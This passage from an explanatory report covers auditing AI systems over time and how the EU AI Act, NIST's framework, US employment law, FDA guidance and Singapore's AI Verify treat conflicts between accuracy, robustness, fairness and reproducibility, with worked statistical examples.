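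An organization can look for unannounced changes by rerunning a fixed set of cases. If a system normally gives identical answers and an update changes 2% of its decisions, a set of 200 cases has a 98% chance of including at least one that changes. For a language model whose answers vary, the evaluator has to check whether the new answers differ from the old ones more often than the old version's answers differed between runs. The fixed set should stay private. The evaluator also needs new cases, because a system can get worse on current cases while its answers to old ones stay the same.

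To interpret failure counts for language models and agents, evaluators need a record of how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. This one incident shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often. If an old agent fails 4 times in 2,000 tasks and a new one fails 6 times in 6,000, the new agent has more failures but half the failure rate.

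### What to check and when

An evaluator can immediately check run-to-run consistency, robustness to planned changes, gaps in selection rates and, for language models, over-refusal, because these don't depend on later outcomes. The evaluator can also check accuracy immediately if experts can judge the answers, as with a summary of a document. When the system predicts something that hasn't happened yet, the evaluator has to wait for the outcome before measuring accuracy, calibration and gaps in error rates.

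A system that is fair at launch may not stay fair, as the X-ray study found when models moved to new hospitals. The schedule below is for a system that makes predictions about people. The timing of the routine checks should depend on how many cases the system handles and how much harm an undetected problem could do.

| When | What to check | What to do if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | All four criteria, and the current human process on the same cases | Delay the launch, or limit where the system is used |
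| Every week | Answers to the fixed test cases, missing data and the share of people flagged | Find out whether the software or the population has changed |
| Every month | Selection rates by group, staff overrides, and the share of flags that proved correct | Review individual cases and collect more data |
| Every six months | Accuracy and error rates by group for known outcomes, including random checks of unflagged cases | Adjust the cut-off, retrain the model or suspend its use |
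| Before any change to the model, prompt, tools, cut-off or staff procedure | Old and new versions on the same cases, with repeated runs if answers vary | Keep or restore the old version |
| Each year, when another group's outcomes are complete | Final accuracy, calibration and error-rate gaps | Correct the provisional results and reconsider whether to keep the system |

The six-month interval follows Dribia's recommendation to report on RisCanvi's accuracy and bias at least that often. Repeated checks cause false alarms, just as comparing many groups does. If one gap is tested monthly at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. An organization can use a stricter threshold for routine checks and confirm a warning on new cases before changing the system. But it should suspend use immediately if a confirmed failure could cause serious harm.

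## What laws and standards require when criteria conflict

None of the laws and standards below sets a minimum score for all four criteria. When two criteria conflict, most let the developer choose a balance but expect an explanation. The EU's AI Act and US employment discrimination law are binding, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, are voluntary. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how medical device makers can get advance approval for planned updates.

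| Instrument | Criteria covered | Number | If criteria conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, robustness, consistent performance, bias in data | None | The provider seeks "an appropriate balance" and documents trade-offs |
| NIST framework | Accuracy, robustness, fairness | None | The organization decides openly and justifies its decision |
| US employment law | Selection rates, and whether a test relates to the job | Four-fifths, as a warning sign | A job-related test can stay unless a less discriminatory alternative would serve as well |
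| FDA guidance on planned updates | Performance after each update | Proposed by the manufacturer | An update that fails its own criteria is not released |
| AI Verify | Robustness and fairness by testing, reproducibility by checklist | None | The developer decides |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's main testing requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that make credit decisions or form part of certain regulated products. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 15* covers accuracy and robustness, *Article 10* covers bias in data, *Article 9* covers risk management and testing, and *Annex IV* lists what the provider, usually the developer, must document.

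Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Robustness includes resilience to faults and inconsistencies, and the cybersecurity rules cover inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum accuracy.

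The Act addresses fairness mainly through data. Article 10 requires providers to check their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. It doesn't specify a fairness metric, and a system built on carefully checked data can still fail to detect illness in one group twice as often as in another. Annex IV partly fills this gap by requiring providers to document accuracy for specific groups and the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts".

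Reproducibility gets the least attention. None of these provisions requires a retrained model to make the same predictions, or a second evaluator to reach the same verdict. The documentation must include software versions, the intended hardware, and signed and dated test reports, all of which would help a second evaluator. The provisions don't explicitly require it to include the number format, which changed the verdict of the employment audit described earlier.

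When requirements conflict, Article 9 requires providers to consider how they interact and achieve "an appropriate balance". Annex IV requires a record of "any possible trade-off made" in the technical solutions chosen. A provider that gives up two points of accuracy to narrow a fairness gap must therefore record that decision, but neither text determines whether it was right.

Article 9 requires the risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall risk, so a low overall risk can't make up for one unacceptable hazard. It also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, so they can't lower the pass mark after seeing the results.

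The article doesn't explain what a probabilistic threshold is. It may mean a threshold that must be met with a stated level of confidence, such as 95% confidence that a fairness gap is below 5 points. A system with a measured gap of 3 points would pass if the standard error were 1 point, because the upper 95% confidence bound would be about 4.6 points. If the standard error were 2 points, the bound would be about 6.3 and the system would fail.

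### Sensitive data and repeat audits

To measure a fairness gap, an evaluator needs to know who belongs to each group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when other data would not be enough. It extends this permission to organizations that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk, but doesn't require bias testing in either case.

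The safeguards on sensitive data make an audit harder to repeat. Providers must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An outside evaluator may therefore be unable to recalculate a gap between groups from the original records. If the provider kept counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, the evaluator could check the arithmetic, but not whether the provider had assigned people to the right groups.

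### Late standards and later deadlines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The 2026 regulation moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, so the rules might not apply to a welfare agency's older system until then.

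One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognizes in its Official Journal. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

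The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*, points out that the standard's interpretation of fairness will shape what compliance means in practice. It therefore matters who writes the standards, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked to be more open about how they are developed. Until the standards exist, providers have to describe their own solutions in the technical documentation.

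Ordinary discrimination law still applies in the meantime. Napolitano cites 2025 decisions by equality bodies in the Netherlands and France, which found that Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way. Neither body needed a fairness threshold in the AI Act to reach that conclusion.

### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's framework warns that improving one characteristic can harm another. For example, when data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can affect fairness. The framework sets no order of priority and asks organizations to resolve these trade-offs in a transparent and justifiable way.

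In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. It did not recommend changing the framework's approach to trade-offs.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

US employment law gives a more definite answer to some conflicts between accuracy and fairness. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that appears neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If an applicant shows that a hiring test has this effect, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

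Suppose an employer uses model A in the table below. The models and figures are invented.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting job performance | Selection rates of two groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% and 30% | 0.60 |
| B | 80% | 48% and 38% | 0.79 |
| C | 76% | 45% and 41% | 0.91 |

Model B is a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative, because it is just as accurate and has a smaller disparity. Model C is a harder case, because the statute doesn't specify how much accuracy an employer must give up. Predictive multiplicity makes alternatives like B easier to find, because equally accurate models can select different people.

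Title VII also prohibits employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests according to race or sex. US employers therefore cannot use the most accurate way to equalize selection rates, which is to set a separate cut-off for each group. As a result, they can lose more accuracy by equalizing those rates than they would at the theoretical frontier.

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, but sample size and statistical significance also matter. If an employer selects 50% of 1,000 applicants from one group and 42% of 1,000 from another, the ratio is 0.84, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If it selects 10 of 20 from one group and 7 of 20 from the other, the ratio is 0.70, but the difference is three people and could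 easily be due to chance.

In April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they are less likely to have a federal agency's help.

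Some states and cities have their own requirements. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, can be evidence in a discrimination case. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual independent audit and publish the ratios between groups' selection rates. The city's rules don't set a passing score or require the auditor to measure accuracy, so the published results can't show whether a less discriminatory tool would work as well.

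### Planned updates to medical devices

Medical device regulation offers a way to set thresholds for a particular product. Under FDA guidance completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to a device's AI model, how the manufacturer will test them and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes that meet those criteria without submitting a new application each time.

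Suppose the plan requires a model to detect a disease in at least 85% of affected patients in every age group. An update raises the overall detection rate from 88% to 91% but lowers the rate for patients over 75 from 86% to 82%. The manufacturer could not release this update under the plan. A plan with only an overall threshold would have allowed it, so the protection depends on including a criterion for each age group.

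In the EU, manufacturers may face a different combination of rules. The 2026 regulation requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws give equal or better protection and can replace some of the AI Act's requirements.

### What testing toolkits leave open

Singapore's government introduced AI Verify in 2022. The toolkit runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability on conventional models that classify cases or predict numbers, and uses checklists for other principles, including reproducibility. It reports the results but does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe, so completing an assessment does not mean that a system meets legal requirements.

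Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing*, built a dashboard that shows fairness, robustness, transparency and several other properties together. They tried it on German credit records and on more than 16,000 news articles about the war in Ukraine. They note that no standard measure exists for comparing the robustness of different models. A law that required a minimum robustness score would therefore have to specify the test.

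### Benchmarks for government agents

The review by Rystrøm and colleagues, which found no agent benchmark that met all its criteria for use in government, covered about 1,300 papers. The researchers checked whether each benchmark:

- linked its tasks into a realistic process, instead of testing them separately
- used realistic tasks and data
- covered work specific to the public sector
- reported cost
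- reported fairness

Of the papers, 1.9% reported fairness, 20.7% reported cost, and only one paper reported both. The researchers left robustness out of the criteria because papers defined it in too many ways.

A language model did most of the classification, and the researchers checked it against their own labels for a sample of 54 papers. Agreement was weak on whether a benchmark tested a whole process. The model labelled more benchmarks as doing so than the researchers did, so it is less likely to have overlooked one that qualified. But it classified 15% of papers as specific to the public sector, compared with the researchers' 24%, so it could have missed some relevant work. The shortage of fairness and cost measures is better established, because agreement on both was high.

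### Fixed thresholds or documented choices

Supporters of fixed thresholds argue that a developer who chooses both the measure and the pass mark can make almost any system look acceptable. As the RisCanvi example showed, the same gap can fail a limit on the difference between groups but pass a limit on the ratio, and a developer could document and justify either test. A common threshold would make systems easier to compare and give the people they affect a clearer basis for complaint.

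Opponents reply that one number can't suit every use. Rystrøm and colleagues note that equal performance between groups may be the right aim when screening résumés, while in medical diagnosis a minimum standard of accuracy for every group may matter more. A law that demanded both equal error rates and equal predictive value would also impose requirements that conflict mathematically when groups' base rates differ.

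A threshold can also be unreliable when samples are small. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of one group and 42.5% of another in the long run, a ratio of 0.85. In an audit of 100 applicants from each group, the measured ratio would have about a 35% chance of falling below 0.80. With 1,000 from each group, the chance would be about 11%. A regulator that sets a threshold therefore also needs to set a minimum sample size or level of confidence.

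Raza and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Their framework gives an agent the lowest safety rating if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, whatever its other scores. An organization that combines scores for a decision must declare the weights before testing and justify them for the intended use. None of the framework's three fixed cut-offs concerns fairness. The 20% limit also shows how hard it is to choose a general cut-off, since an agent with 19% unsafe actions would avoid the automatic lowest rating, but few hospitals would accept it.

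Regulators could instead set the measure for each use and treat a poor score as a reason to demand an explanation. US employment law already works roughly this way, since a large disparity leads to questions about necessity and alternatives rather than an automatic ban. This approach allows for differences between jobs, but it works only if someone can examine the explanation and reject it. Under the 2026 regulation, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain an AI system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. They will be able to check the provider's reasons for a trade-off, but without an agreed standard they will have to decide for themselves whether those reasons are good enough.
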